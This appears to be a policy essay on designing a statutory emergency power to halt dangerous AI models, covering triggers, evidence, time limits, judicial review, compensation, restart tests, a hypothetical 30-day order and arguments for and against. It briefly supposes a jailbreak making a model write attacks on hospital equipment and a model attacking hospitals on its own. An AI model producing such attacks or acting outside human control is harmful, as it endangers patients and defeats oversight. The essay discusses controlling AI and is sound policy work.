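- Rep. Trahan's office's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A halt power could borrow that threshold.
- A U.S. Senate bill from 2025 would forbid companies to deploy advanced AI systems unless they had met its requirements, with fines of at least $1 million a day. This is a condition for deployment, not an emergency power.
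- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026, would prohibit AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules.

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system. If such a system could kill everyone, as some people think, a temporary halt would be inadequate. But the proposed pause would have no fixed end, and it would last for years if the new agency wrote its rules as slowly as TSA has worked on its cybersecurity rule.

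### What should trigger an order, and who should issue it

The trigger for an emergency order can be an event, such as a model breaking into a hospital's network, or an ability, such as writing software that could break into one. An event is easier to prove and harder for officials to abuse, but requiring one means waiting until somebody has been harmed. A trigger based on ability allows earlier action, but it would also cover models that defenders use safely every day. The pipeline definition is a reasonable compromise because it would let officials act on a predicted harm that would probably be serious and might occur before an ordinary proceeding ended. Tying that definition to the FRONTIER Act's threshold would keep officials from using the power over offensive answers or minor bugs.

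The evidence required should depend on how long the order lasts. For the first three days, a demonstration that government testers can reproduce should be enough. To continue the order, officials should have to prove their case on the balance of the evidence, as the pipeline agency does. Requiring that much proof at the start would protect developers better but could leave a real attack running for days.

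Officials also need a way to collect the evidence. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and everything the developer's employees can see, and can make the developer turn off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. This lets officials check a developer's claims, but it also gives them, and anyone who hacks them, access to the model they are trying to control.

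One official can act faster than a committee. The Kill Switch Act requires that official to consult two others, which might take an hour if they are available and much longer if they disagree. A more serious problem is that the official may have no one to ask about the technology. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reported that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The deciding official should also have no part in buying AI from the company subject to the order, unlike the Pentagon negotiator who assessed Anthropic.

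### How much to stop, and for how long

Officials should halt only as much of an AI system as necessary to remove the danger, which will often be one tool or access for one group of users. A narrow order spares everyone else, but it takes longer to write and may leave a way around it, as CISA's first Ivanti measures did. A law could let officials widen an order the same day if the first version fails, and order a complete halt at the outset when nobody yet knows which part is dangerous.

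An emergency order should never require a developer to delete a model. A developer can restart a model it has switched off, but deletion is permanent, even if the order was a mistake, and destroys evidence that investigators need. The Kill Switch Act's requirement to preserve the weights is therefore sensible, though a saved copy needs guarding.

If an order expires automatically, officials who want to continue it have to gather evidence before the deadline. Otherwise, the developer has to persuade reluctant officials to reopen their decision. The main drawback of automatic expiry is that a developer might wait for the deadline instead of making repairs. Australia's 20-day limit seems long for a public AI service if only one official has approved the halt. Allowing one official to halt a service for three days, or for up to 30 with somebody else's approval, would give officials time to act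 without letting a weak order run for weeks. An extension beyond 30 days should require new evidence.

That approval could come from a board, like TSA's, or from a judge. A board of technical experts could question the evidence better than most judges, but experts who work for the same president may be reluctant to refuse approval. A judge is more independent and can appoint an expert adviser. Judges already approve urgent search warrants at night, so three days should be enough for an initial review of the evidence. If the judge does not decide in time, the order should lapse.

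### Hearing, publication and compensation

The Constitution may already require some kind of hearing, but a statute can set a deadline for it. Two weeks would give both sides time to test the model and bring witnesses. A shorter deadline would help a company that is losing customers, but the judge would have to decide on poorer evidence. The deadline for the government's answer matters most, because the right to petition within 48 hours does little to help a company if officials can take a month to respond.

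Officials should publish the order within a day, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. The pipeline agency posts its emergency orders on its website and prints them in the Federal Register, and papers filed in any challenge go on a public docket. Customers need to know what has stopped and for how long, and other developers need to know whether their models have the same flaw. Even a brief notice might send attackers looking for the attack method, so a judge should be able to allow a few days' delay.

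The European rules offer a way to handle secret evidence. Before the Commission fines a developer, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the whole file, but they can't share protected documents with the company. This is better than showing the evidence only to a judge. Its weakness is that the developer's own engineers, who know the model best, would not see those documents.

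Neither pipeline power offers compensation. Leaving it out of an AI power would also be the cheapest choice, but a government that pays nothing for its mistakes has less reason to avoid them. At $20 million a day, the invented figure from the earlier example about notice, a mistaken halt of eighteen days would cost $360 million. Full compensation on that scale would probably deter officials from issuing orders they should issue. A law could instead provide a capped payment when a judge finds that officials had no reasonable basis for the order. Customers should be able to claim too, since they had no part in the dispute.

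### Restart criteria

The order should state what the developer has to do to end it. In June, an official told Axios that Anthropic's Fable 5 had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic could not have met that condition, however well it repaired the model. The government's need to strengthen its systems might be a real reason for delay, but it should then have to set itself a deadline.

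With specific tests, engineers know what to work on and a judge has something to apply. But on the first day, officials may understand the problem too poorly to choose the right tests. CISA took more than three weeks to write its rules for reconnecting SolarWinds software. A law could let officials revise the tests if they explain what they have learned, but it should forbid them from adding demands about other products, political content or government contracts.

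### A hypothetical 30-day order

The following case is hypothetical, and no existing law sets its timetable. Someone publishes a method that makes a popular AI model write working attacks on hospital equipment.

| Day | What happens | If it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9 a.m. | Government testers reproduce the method and send the developer the prompts and answers | Officials have no basis for an order |
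| 1, 11 a.m. | The developer shows, with logs, that the method works only through the model's coding tool | Officials decide without a reply |
| 1, noon | The official orders the developer to switch off that tool for everyone and lists the tests for restoring it | The whole model keeps running |
| 2 | Officials publish the order without the method and check from test accounts that the tool is off | Daily fines begin if the tool is still on |
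| 4 | A judge reads the evidence and extends the order to day 30 | The order lapses at noon |
| 5 | The developer submits a repair and requests a hearing, arguing that the restart tests are too broad | The tool stays off until day 30 |
| 8 | The repair blocks the published method, and the tool returns for known business customers | The developer can ask the judge to restore it |
| 12 | At the hearing, officials must prove that the remaining restriction is necessary | The restriction lapses |
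| 14 | The judge limits the tests to the published method and close variations | The restriction lapses |
| 16 | The repair passes, and the tool returns for everyone | The restriction continues until day 30 |
| 30 | The order expires, and officials publish an account of what happened | Only a judge can approve an extension |

Business customers lose the coding tool for seven days and the public loses it for fifteen. The public's wait is only four days shorter than Fable 5's absence, but the rest of the model stays available throughout. Much of the delay comes from the argument over the restart tests, so officials could save more time by preparing standard tests in advance than by shortening the hearing.

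If the model were attacking hospitals by itself, the official should order a halt at 9 a.m. and hear the developer's reply afterwards. The timetable also requires the government to have skilled testers on call and a judge with a security clearance. Without them, the deadlines would mostly cause orders to lapse.

### The case for a statute

Lieu and Moran argue that people need a reliable way to stop an out-of-control AI system. A supporter quoted in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, points out that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September, two months after the bill appeared, which is good evidence for that concern.

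Others want a statute because they distrust the power officials already use. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, accepted that the government should be able to block dangerous models but called the June order "the worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after release. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to hold hearings and write a framework with clear processes. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also wants Congress to set testing standards and make clear who is in charge.

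Statutory limits are useful even though officials can ignore them, because courts can enforce them. Hegseth ignored the limits in section 3252, and Judge Lin ruled against him partly because he had skipped the required steps.

TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* described the bill as another continuity risk for businesses that depend on AI. But that risk already exists, as Fable 5's customers discovered, and a law requiring narrow orders with published end dates would make it easier to plan for.

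### The case that officials would abuse it

In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, Loesel (2026) argues that a government that can hold up a company's product can demand almost anything in return. His example is China, which began requiring companies to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended the system to public generative AI services in 2023. By his account, the requirement was light at first, but regulators came to withhold approval until satisfied with a model's safety and politics. An American administration might first ask for protection against cyberattacks and later ask why a model disagrees with its policies.

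Loesel's criticism of government review before release partly applies to halt orders too. Under a halt power, a company needs no permission to launch, but the threat of a halt can make it seek permission anyway, as Kessler more or less acknowledged to Congress. Automatic expiry and a ban on unrelated demands would weaken the threat but not remove it, because even three days offline could ruin an important product launch.

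Some people would welcome licensing. Mark and Scher describe an approval system modelled on those for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, meant to prevent emergencies. They also warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. If they are right, an approval system would still need an emergency power for dangers its reviewers miss, just as the FAA needed one after it had certified the 737 MAX.

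### The case that voluntary agreements suffice

Loesel's alternative is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers agreed to do so in May 2026. He favours a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that companies share models with new abilities a few weeks before release. The proposal would need no new law. Companies have some reason to cooperate, because a disaster would hurt them too. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are evidence that a developer will sometimes stop expensive work without an order.

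Cooperation works better than an order when the government and the company agree there is a danger. It is quick, avoids court, and reveals more than an inspector could find alone. The Brennan Center asked what happens when the two disagree, or when the government has not finished its tests within the 30 days that the June executive order allows. Under a voluntary system, the company can release the model anyway. Voluntary agreements also don't bind developers that never signed them.

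Loesel published his article on 7 May, five weeks before the export order. Anthropic was already cooperating with government testers by then, but the government still coerced it once the two sides disagreed about the jailbreak. A president who believes that a model is dangerous will probably look for a way to stop it, whether or not Congress has provided one.
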